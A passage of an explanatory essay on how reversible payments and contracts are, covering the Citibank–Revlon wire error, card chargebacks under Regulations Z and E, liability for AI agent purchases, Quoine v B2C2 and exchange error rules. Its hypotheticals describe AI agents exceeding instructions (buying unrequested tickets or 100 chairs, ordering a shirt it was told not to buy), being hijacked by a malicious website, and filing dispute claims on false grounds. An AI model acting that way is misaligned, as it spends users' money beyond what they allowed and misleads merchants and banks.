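In *Finality does not exist in payments*, Patrick McKenzie argues that a payment's finality is best understood as a probability. The odds of a reversal depend on the payment system, the facts of the transaction, the relationship between the parties and the governing law. He considers a wire more final than a card payment, but says professionals don't treat it as absolutely final, because a society won't let an important institution like a bank fail over a clerical error.

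His main evidence is how banks routinely handle wires sent to the wrong account, a process few customers ever see. Someone in the sending bank's operations department calls a counterpart at the receiving institution and explains the mistake. The two often agree within minutes on what to do, then record the deal in a short "hold harmless" agreement. In it, the sending bank promises to cover the receiving institution's losses if a court later finds that the receiving institution shouldn't have returned the money.

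That promise addresses the problem that section 4A-211 leaves open. The receiving bank hesitates because it may be unable to recover the money from its own customer, and the agreement moves this risk to the party that made the mistake without needing a judge or a change in the law.

McKenzie writes as someone who knows the industry, and the routine he describes is plausible, but he gives no data on how often these calls succeed. His only estimate of volume is that a few days of hold harmless agreements probably cover about $4.5 billion. He also says the system assumes sophisticated parties acting in good faith, and that a wire is usually large enough to justify a person's attention. International transfers are riskier because banks in different countries don't all trust each other equally. A small company whose agent has sent $5,000 abroad is much less likely to get its money back than a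 large bank with a personal contact at a nearby bank.

McKenzie gives the example of a 2016 theft of bitcoin then worth $70 million. The US government partially reversed the transfer six years later, although bitcoin's design makes a reversal extremely unlikely after as little as an hour. By 2022, the price of bitcoin had risen so much that McKenzie puts the transaction at about $4.5 billion.

The original transfer stayed in the ledger, and the coins moved again in new transactions once the government controlled them. In the terms used earlier, the transfer was not physically reversible, but the law made it partly reversible in practice. This is good evidence that a technical rule doesn't settle who owns something. The effort took several federal agencies more than five years, which nobody will repeat for one invoice, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary losses.

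Some senders have also asked for their money back and lost. In *Banque Worms*, decided by New York's highest court in 1991, a company called Spedley owed money to a bank, Banque Worms, and the debt was due. Spedley told its own bank, Security Pacific, to repay the loan, then told it to pay someone else instead. Security Pacific sent nearly $2 million to Banque Worms by mistake and asked for it back as soon as it realised. Banque Worms refused, and the court let it keep the money.

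*In Re: Citibank* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains that New York law normally requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it, unless they have relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. *Banque Worms*, a New York decision, added an exception called discharge for value. A creditor can keep a mistaken payment that settles a debt it is owed if it did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. The New York court reasoned that people who receive money they are entitled to should not have to wonder whether they may keep it.

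The exception resembles the rule that protects an innocent buyer of a car from its earlier owner. The creditor gives up its claim against the debtor in return for the money, and the law protects that exchange.

A case like this is consistent with McKenzie's claim, which is only that the odds of reversal are below 100%. But that claim makes his title less reassuring than it sounds. If finality is a probability, some payments will turn out to be final, and a sender may not find out which ones until the recipient has refused.

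### Citibank and Revlon

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to companies that had lent money to Revlon, a cosmetics business. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, repaying the entire outstanding principal of a loan that wasn't due for another three years.

Citibank was the administrative agent for the loan, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. That day it had to move some of the lenders into a new loan. The easiest way to do this in its payment software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off every lender, while directing the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL", and enter the wash account's number beside each, but he ticked only "PRINCIPAL".

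Citibank required three people to approve such a transfer. A contractor's employee entered it, his manager checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three wrongly believed that the single box was enough. Adding reviewers protects against carelessness, but the second and third reviewers added almost no protection here because they misunderstood the software in the same way as the first.

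Flexcube then displayed a correct warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but it didn't show the amount. The manager expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". He would probably have stopped if the screen had shown $902 million. An approval gate for an agent's payments can fail in the same way if it shows the type of action but not the amount.

The manager found the discrepancy at about nine the next morning. His colleagues first suspected a software fault, and Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m. In response, managers acting for roughly 200 lenders returned about $385 million, or 43% of the principal. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

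The ten lenders had a strong reason to refuse. Investors thought that Revlon was deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. If the lenders had returned the $500 million, they would have held a claim worth $100 million to $150 million instead. Most of them had also authorised a lawsuit accusing Revlon and Citibank of stripping the loan of its collateral. The suit was filed at 2:06 p.m. on the day after the payment, 19 minutes before the first recall notices went out.

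Judge Michael Park's separate opinion in the later appeal, *In re: Citibank* (2022), quotes employees of one lender's manager joking about the person responsible: "maybe the dog hit the keyboard". Another employee wrote that the creditors could "take the money and run". Hold harmless agreements rely on sophisticated institutions like these. Professional courtesy was enough to get the money back from some of them, but not where the recipient had hundreds of millions of dollars to gain.

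Citibank sued within a week, and the trial court froze the money. After a trial in December 2020, Judge Jesse Furman ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep it. He applied the rule from *Banque Worms* because the lenders were creditors, had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and, in his view, had no notice of the mistake.

Furman also declined to keep the money frozen while Citibank appealed. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*, the bank feared that it might struggle to collect even if it won, once the managers had distributed the funds. The money stayed frozen during the appeal anyway, as Park notes. This probably helped Citibank's chances of recovering it as much as the bank's legal arguments did, because the lenders could not pass the money on to investors who would then have had to give it up.

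In September 2022 the Court of Appeals reversed the result for two reasons. The debt was not yet due, so the lenders had no present right to repayment. They also had notice of the mistake, because the circumstances should have made them suspicious. Revlon looked unable to pay, it had given none of the advance notice that the contract required, and the lenders' statements mentioned only interest. Loeb & Loeb (2022), a law firm, says these "red warning flags" would have led a reasonably prudent person to make inquiries. One manager's staff had asked among themselves, "Could this be a mistake?", but none of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to find out.

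Park agreed with the result but thought the case was much simpler. In his view, people can't keep money they receive by mistake unless they are already entitled to it, and these lenders weren't. It is hard to disagree with him. But in 2021 an experienced judge studied the same facts and reached the opposite conclusion about half a billion dollars, which is more troubling for anyone trying to predict such rulings if the case was as simple as Park thought.

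The court refused the lenders' request for a larger group of judges to review the decision (American Banker, *Citi's $500 million win holds, with Revlon lenders denied review*). In December 2022 the two sides told the trial court they had reached an agreement and about three quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case ended after the last lenders agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million (Bloomberg, *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory*).

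Citibank eventually established its right to the money, but only after more than two years of litigation. A lawyer who considered only the general rule in August 2020 could have called the payment legally reversible, but in 2021 the only court to have ruled on it said that it wasn't. Revlon, the borrower, filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 while the appeal was pending, so Citibank could not have counted on it to cover the loss if the appeal had failed.

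Citibank could afford to wait 28 months for $500 million. At 1% annual interest, the delay would cost about $11.7 million, before legal fees. A small business that accidentally sent away its payroll would have the same legal arguments, but its employees would expect their wages that Friday.

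## Can a card payment made by an agent be reversed?

Citibank had to go to court when lenders refused to return its money. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard allow chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank reclaims a payment through the network's dispute process, even if the merchant objects. But the cardholder needs a recognised ground, and an agent's misunderstanding usually doesn't qualify as one.

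Suppose a traveller tells her agent to buy one refundable plane ticket. The agent instead buys two non-refundable tickets at $300 each and charges $600 to her credit card. The airline issues exactly the tickets the agent ordered.

### Cancellation, refund and chargeback

A card purchase has two stages. In authorisation, the bank that issued the card (the issuer) approves the amount and sets it aside. In capture, the merchant claims the money. Before capture, the merchant can cancel the authorisation. The issuer then releases the hold, and no money moves. A shop that captures payment when it ships an order might have a day or two to cancel, while an airline that issues tickets immediately may have only minutes.

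After capture, the merchant can still give a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction. Only a chargeback can return the money without the merchant's agreement.

| Method | Who decides | When | What the cardholder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled authorisation | The merchant | Before capture | The merchant's agreement |
| Refund | The merchant | After capture | The merchant's agreement, or a right to return the purchase |
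| Chargeback | The issuer, then the network if the banks disagree | Within deadlines set by law and the network | A recognised ground |

To start a chargeback, the traveller tells her issuer what is wrong with the charge. The issuer chooses the network's code for that kind of complaint, usually credits her account provisionally, and claims the $600 from the airline's bank. That bank takes the money from the airline and generally charges it a fee. The airline can accept the loss or send evidence, such as the booking record and the fare terms on its website. If the evidence convinces the issuer, the issuer charges the traveller again. If the two banks still disagree, one of them can ask the network to arbitrate, and the loser pays a fee that may exceed the price of a small purchase.

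US law adds its own deadlines, which for credit cards are in Regulation Z. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* requires the traveller's written notice to reach the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the error. The issuer then has two complete billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Meanwhile, she can withhold the $600, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report her as delinquent. After the deadline for resolving the dispute, the issuer can't take back a credit it has given her, even if new evidence shows that the charge was correct.

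Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The money has already left the account, so the provisional credit matters more. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that a bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for a point-of-sale debit purchase, if it provisionally credits the account. If it then rejects the claim, it takes the credit back. If $600 returns to the account after two weeks, an agent could record the purchase as reversed more than two months before the bank decides.

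Businesses get less protection than consumers. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, the limits on liability for unauthorised use cover business credit cards, but Regulation Z otherwise applies only to consumer credit. If the office manager's agent orders the wrong printer on a company card, the company has to rely mainly on the network's rules and its contracts with the issuer and the seller.

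### Four grounds for disputing the tickets

The networks use many detailed codes, but most disputes fall into four groups.

| Ground | A case that fits | The two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | A thief uses a stolen card number | Probably not, because the traveller gave the agent her card |
| Not delivered | The airline takes the money but issues no ticket | No, it issued both |
| Not as described | The airline's website called the tickets refundable | No, it sold them as non-refundable |
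| Processing error | The airline charges $600 twice for one order | No, it charged the correct price once |

Regulation Z lists "delivery of the wrong quantity" as a billing error, but the quantity is wrong only if it differs from what the parties agreed. The traveller wanted one ticket, but the airline agreed to sell two and delivered two, so this provision doesn't cover her purchase.

A better argument is that she never accepted the second ticket. The regulation covers goods or services "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee". The airline would reply that the agent was her designee and accepted both tickets for her. State law determines whether anyone accepted them, so she can't be sure when she files the dispute.

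The traveller would be more tempted to use the processing ground if the agent bought the second ticket by accident. Suppose the agent's first tool call timed out, so it treated the purchase as failed and tried again. The traveller's statement would show two identical $300 charges, as if one purchase had been charged twice, but the airline's records would show two separate orders and two valid tickets.

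Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise against the issuer any claim she has against the merchant, up to the amount still unpaid on the disputed purchase. She must first try to resolve the problem with the merchant. This can help a customer whose goods are defective, but it doesn't create new claims. The traveller has no claim against the airline, because it provided what it agreed to provide and her complaint is about her agent.

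Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) illustrates the same gap with a family holiday. The agent stays within budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so existing dispute processes may offer a remedy but don't clearly establish who should bear the loss.

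### When does the law treat the agent as authorised?

An issuer can approve a charge that the cardholder did not permit. For debit cards, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, excludes transfers by anyone the consumer "furnished" with the card, PIN or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission.

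This holds even when the agent goes beyond its instructions. In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" for transfers made by a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. Telling the bank that the person is no longer authorized protects the consumer only from later transfers. If the traveller's agent had paid by debit card on Monday and she had withdrawn its permission on Tuesday, she would still be responsible for the tickets.

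The result is nearly the same for credit cards under Regulation Z. A cardholder who lends someone her card is liable for that person's overspending until she notifies the issuer. If the use was unauthorised, she normally owes at most $50, and nothing for an internet order placed with only the card's details. The traveller therefore probably owes either $600 or nothing, depending on whether the agent was legally authorised.

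Credit cards still offer more protection in other situations. *Disputed Territory* (2020), from the credit union trade group NAFCU, notes that Regulation Z lets cardholders recover money for goods that never arrive, while Regulation E has no equivalent. The two regulations also differ on fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* say that a consumer hasn't furnished access if a fraudster tricks her into sharing her account details, so she keeps her protection.

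The law is less clear if a cardholder willingly gives her card to an agent and a malicious website then tricks the agent. Regulation Z's commentary counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card through fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which could cover a hijacked agent. The matching comment in Regulation E mentions only fraud or robbery used to obtain the means of access. A credit card user therefore seems to have a stronger argument than a debit card user.

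In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks largely settled, because someone who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. However, the commentary's examples all involve humans, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test existing consumer protection law. Goodwin's reading still seems more likely to prevail, because even if a court decided that software can't be a "person" with authority, it could treat the traveller as having made the purchase herself with a tool.

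The UK and the EU also base liability on whether the payer consented. The traveller would have to argue that asking for one refundable ticket was not consent to a $600 charge for two non-refundable ones. The US commentary answers this kind of argument directly, while the UK is considering whether its rules need to change.

From July to October 2026, the UK Treasury consulted on replacing or updating the Payment Services Regulations 2017. *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) says the existing rules predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the rules should adapt to agents, including whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government also plans to let the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, write more flexible rules on how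 payers prove their identity.

The consultation does not propose an answer on liability. Its stated aim is for the UK to lead the world in agent payments, so it is partly meant to remove obstacles for businesses. The EU had provisionally agreed on new payment rules by the time the consultation opened.

### Card network rules and signed records

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Goodwin, a company offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making live purchases from independent merchants in Europe.

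The dispute process has changed less. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from a company that sells agent software, finds no code for agent mistakes in Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026. The same company's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* reports that Visa's rules require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. That may be too short. A charge can take 30 days to appear on a monthly statement, the cardholder then has 60 days to dispute it, and the issuer may take another 90 to investigate. The investigation could therefore end 180 days after the purchase, 60 days after the requirement to keep the confirmation ends. By then the confirmation may have been deleted, unless someone saved a copy when the dispute began.

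The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has gone further and promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. This could help the traveller even if she has no grounds for a chargeback, but only if her agent is registered and American Express agrees that the purchase was an error.

Errors are difficult to prove because the evidence is split among several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The agent provider has the instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

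Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to provide that link. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) describes three digitally signed records. The Intent Mandate contains the user's request and any limits, the Cart Mandate what the agent put together, and the Payment Mandate the charge. The signatures let others check who approved each record and whether anyone has changed it since.

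If the traveller's Intent Mandate specified one refundable ticket and the Cart Mandate listed two non-refundable ones, the mismatch would be obvious, and software could stop the purchase before payment. But suppose she had asked for "something flexible", and the agent recorded this as any ticket that allows free date changes. It could then buy a non-refundable ticket that matched the signed record but wasn't what she meant.

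As Wagman points out, a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest. Signed records can also count against the user. If the app had shown the traveller both tickets and she had approved them without reading, the airline would have good evidence that she agreed to buy them. Even a record that proves the agent made a mistake doesn't determine who pays for it.

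Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a similar record that links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the agent's purchase. In the US, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions in real time. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting those actions across all the companies involved.

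### Who should pay for the agent's mistake?

Banks mostly want their customers to bear the loss. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that the payments company FIS told Congress on 2 December that the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent used should govern liability. That would be predictable, but liability would depend on whether the agent chose a debit card, a credit card or a bank transfer.

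At a banking conference two weeks earlier, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026)). Consumers would benefit from this rule, since they can't inspect the software or negotiate its terms. Providers could reasonably object that some instructions are too vague for anyone to follow reliably.

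OpenAI has avoided much of the problem for now by requiring users to approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026. The wallet's terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns, and preserve existing card dispute rights. Wagman expects the approvals to disappear, because an agent that always has to ask does little more than speed up checkout.

Merchants worry that they will bear losses by default. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk to an agent provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. Worldpay, which processes card payments for merchants, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of losses is largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud.

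Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most easily. For the two tickets, that was probably the agent provider, which could have compared the order with the instruction. The airline couldn't have known that the traveller wanted only one ticket. If she had instead asked for "a cheap flight" and later wanted a refundable one, she could have prevented the problem most easily. The card industry used a similar approach when it introduced chip cards. It made businesses that hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a reason to upgrade.

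### The costs of winning a dispute

A successful chargeback moves the loss to someone else, usually the merchant. Suppose a shop buys headphones for $70 and sells them for $100. If a customer returns them for a refund, the shop can sell them again. If she keeps them and wins a chargeback, the shop loses the $70 it paid for them and perhaps a $20 fee. It then has to sell three more pairs, at a profit of $30 each, to make up the $90.

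Timing matters more with plane tickets. If the traveller disputes the charge a month before the flight, the airline may be able to cancel the tickets and resell the two seats, but it can't do that once the plane has left with them empty.

Goodwin warns that card processors may also penalise or drop merchants with high chargeback rates. Disputes were already increasing before agent shopping became common. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% since 2019.

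The cardholder also takes a risk. Regulation Z forbids a card issuer to close or restrict her account solely because she used her dispute rights in good faith. The rule doesn't protect someone who knowingly makes a false claim, and it doesn't require the airline to keep her as a customer. If the airline closes her loyalty account over a $600 dispute, she could lose her points.

Goodwin expects some consumers who dislike an agent's choice to claim that the goods were "not as agreed", since that is the nearest available ground. When an issuer investigates a claim of unauthorised use, Regulation Z suggests comparing the purchase with the customer's past spending and checking where the goods went. These checks may not reveal whether an agent's purchase was authorised, because an order for the usual brand, sent to the owner's home, will look like the owner's own.

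A false claim would be unfair to the airline, which sold the traveller what her agent ordered. It would also let the agent provider avoid paying for its software's mistake. Agents that can file disputes could make false claims much more common. An agent whose only goal is to recover the $600 might choose the ground most likely to succeed, even if the traveller would never have made that claim herself.

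## Can a contract or a trade made by software be undone?

A chargeback returns the price of a purchase, but it doesn't cancel the contract, and the seller may still sue for the money. Suppose the office manager tells the company's agent to order 10 desk chairs. The agent orders 100 at $80 each from a supplier's website, and the supplier's software accepts at once. The agent could delete the order from the company's records with one more tool call, but the company would still owe $8,000 unless some rule releases it from the contract.

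### How an agent's order binds its user

If an employee had placed the order, the company might argue that the employee had no authority to buy 100 chairs. Actual authority covers what the employer has told the employee to do, which here means ordering ten. Apparent authority arises when the employer's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee may act. If the company had named this employee as its buyer and paid for earlier large orders, the contract would probably bind the company, despite a limit it had never mentioned to the supplier.

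These rules were written for people, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that applying them directly to software is a poor way to understand or manage it. Courts can reach a similar result through attribution, treating what a tool does as an act of the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) takes this approach. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted UETA. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms.

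In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A surprising result alone does not prevent the action from being attributed to that person.

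Attribution may leave the company worse off than if an employee had made the mistake. With an employee, the company could have argued that the supplier had no good reason to believe the employee was authorized to buy so many chairs. It can't argue this about a tool, because the tool's order counts as the company's own. Even after the order is attributed to it, the company can still look for a reason to cancel.

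### What a mistaken buyer has to show

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law. Under its section 153, a party that alone made a mistake can cancel the contract if all of these conditions hold:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which that party made the contract.
- It materially changes the exchange to that party's disadvantage.
- That party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
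- The other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The company can probably meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder, because a party can bear a risk by agreeing to it or by going ahead when it knows its information is limited. The supplier's terms may make every order from the company's account final. Even if they don't, the supplier could argue that anyone who lets software place orders without checking them has accepted that it will sometimes order the wrong thing. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood ask whether this risk is now so well known that customers bear it just by using an agent.

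They illustrate the fourth condition with an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. But if the agent left a note with the booking saying that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas, a receptionist who read it would see the problem. If the hotel's software accepted the booking and nobody read the note, a court would have to decide what the hotel knew.

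### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in a trade made by programs on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers could trade. Its Quoter Program set the prices of these offers using data from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, so the program could no longer fetch prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Someone had switched off the warning that should have reported the failure. Quoine accounted for about 98% of market making on the exchange, so the list of available orders emptied over the next six days.

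B2C2, another market maker, also traded by software. Its program normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange, but would fail if there were too few orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had therefore added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so nobody would normally accept the fallback price.

On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software used the thin order list to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether the customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin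 on behalf of one who had only 13.5.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the balances. This was easy to do, because customers' balances were entries in Quoine's own database and no bitcoin had to move on a blockchain. But Quoine's terms said that once it had filled an order and notified the customer, "such an action is irreversible". B2C2 sued, and four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract.

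Quoine argued that the clause stopped customers from reversing trades but did not apply to the exchange itself. The majority found that the wording made no such distinction. Quoine also relied on a page of risk warnings it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades, where it warned that it might cancel transactions made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the page had not become part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't told customers that it changed their terms. In any case, both programs had worked as designed, so the prices were not aberrant in the sense the warning meant.

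The database still showed the trades as cancelled, but B2C2 was legally entitled to the proceeds. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 instead had a claim for money, in an amount to be settled later. An agent that checked only whether it could reverse an entry in the exchange's database would have missed a liability of millions of dollars.

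### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 should have known it. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this.

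The judges accepted that he had not. Boonen wanted the program to keep running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he had not considered how borrowers' positions might trigger purchases. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine presented the email as proof that Boonen recognised a mistake. The majority thought it came too late to matter and was an odd thing to send if he had planned to profit from such a failure.

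The majority also found that the customers' mistake was not the kind that makes a contract void. In Singapore, as in England, a mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns one of the contract's terms, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Section 153 is broader and covers mistakes about a basic assumption, so it might have given them a better argument, though that argument would still have failed if they bore the risk of the mistake.

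Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would have allowed the reversal because both sides recognised the mistake as soon as they saw the trades, nobody else had acquired an interest in the bitcoin, and Quoine could easily correct the error. This is closer to how most people would judge the case in hindsight. But his approach would leave traders unsure whether a court would consider their profit reasonable, and the majority pointed out that these traders had chosen a system with no final human check.

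The majority's result also seems fair on these facts, since Quoine had caused the failure and could have written a clear cancellation rule. The majority's test would be harsher on an ordinary buyer. The company with 100 chairs would have to show that whoever programmed the supplier's website expected mistaken orders and meant to exploit them. Few suppliers do this, so the company would almost always lose.

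The test also fits language models poorly. Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the court could trace a price back to a programmer's decision. An AI agent may respond differently to the same instruction, and the developer who trained its model doesn't know about the chairs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count then. UNCITRAL considered offering guidance on a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

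The majority said that the knowledge of the person running a program also counts, up to the moment of the contract, and this part of the ruling applies easily to AI agents. If an owner notices an agent buying obviously mispriced goods and lets it continue, the shop may be able to cancel the sales.

### Rights to correct an error

Section 10 of UETA was written for online mistakes, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is one state's version. Someone who mistakenly orders 100 chairs from an automated website can cancel if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation page before the order goes through.

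The section covers "an error made by the individual" while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Stern and Greenwood read it as also letting customers reverse a purchase when their own agent offers no way to correct its errors, but the wording doesn't support this. The office manager asked for the right number of chairs, and the company's own agent made the error. The Act's drafters explained that this part covers only human errors and left a program's errors mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

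Under another part of section 10, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel a mistaken order that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the supplier had agreed to telephone the company's office manager about any order for more than 20 chairs, but shipped 100 without calling. The company could then cancel, even though its own software had caused the error. It would not have this right if the supplier had called and the office manager had approved the order without listening.

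UNCITRAL's model law has an optional article on unexpected actions by an agent. Under this article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. It covers errors by the user's own agent and protects businesses as well as consumers. But it applies only where a country has enacted it, and the parties can agree to exclude it.

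The article may also become less useful as people learn more about AI, because an order for the wrong quantity is harder to call unexpected when agents are known to make that mistake. The supplier may also have no reason to think that a business doesn't want 100 chairs. The article would work best for an absurd order, such as 100,000 chairs for a company with ten employees.

### The right to change your mind

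European Union law often gives consumers a simpler solution. The Consumer Rights Directive normally gives someone who buys from a business online 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. For goods, the period usually runs from delivery. The buyer doesn't need to prove what the agent misunderstood or what the seller knew, so the right applies whether the agent made a mistake or the buyer changed their mind.

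The buyer usually pays to send the goods back, and may owe something if the goods have lost value through more handling than was needed to inspect them. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but can wait until the goods arrive or the buyer proves they have been sent. A consumer whose agent bought two chairs instead of one might lose €20 in postage and an afternoon to repacking.

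The exceptions cover many things people might ask an agent to buy, including custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, hotel rooms for particular dates, and downloads that have started with the buyer's consent and an acknowledgement that this ends the right. Passenger transport is also excluded, so the right would not help a traveller whose agent bought the wrong plane tickets. It also does not help the office manager, because the company is not a consumer.

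Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function wherever the right of withdrawal applies. It must be easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer enters or confirms a few details and then confirms the withdrawal, and the seller has to acknowledge it with the date and time.

An agent could probably use this function too, which would make it quicker to correct a mistaken purchase. But withdrawal can be difficult to undo. If an agent cancels the wrong order and the shop has sold out, the buyer has no right to make the shop restore the contract. Permission to buy therefore shouldn't automatically include permission to withdraw.

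### How exchanges cancel erroneous trades

Stock exchanges need to decide quickly which mistaken trades will stand, because the buyer may resell the shares within seconds. US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades under rules based on the price rather than on what anyone knew. A trader generally has to ask for a review within 30 minutes. The exchange then compares the price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the error. In 2012, an exchange could cancel a trade made during normal hours only if the two prices differed by at least the following amounts:

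| What went wrong | Minimum difference from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Trades in one stock priced at $25 or less | 10% |
| Trades in one stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Trades in one stock priced above $50 | 3% |
| An event affecting 5 to 19 stocks | 10% |
| An event affecting 20 or more stocks | 30% |

Exchanges had adopted these limits after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. They cancelled only those trades from the crash that were at least 60% away from earlier prices, a threshold they chose afterward. Traders who bought during the crash couldn't know which purchases the exchanges would cancel. Fixed limits solved that problem, but a very expensive error could fall just inside them and not be cancelled.

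Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, made such an error on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders accidentally activated. The function did not track whether Knight had already filled an order, so it kept sending more orders to the market to fill it.

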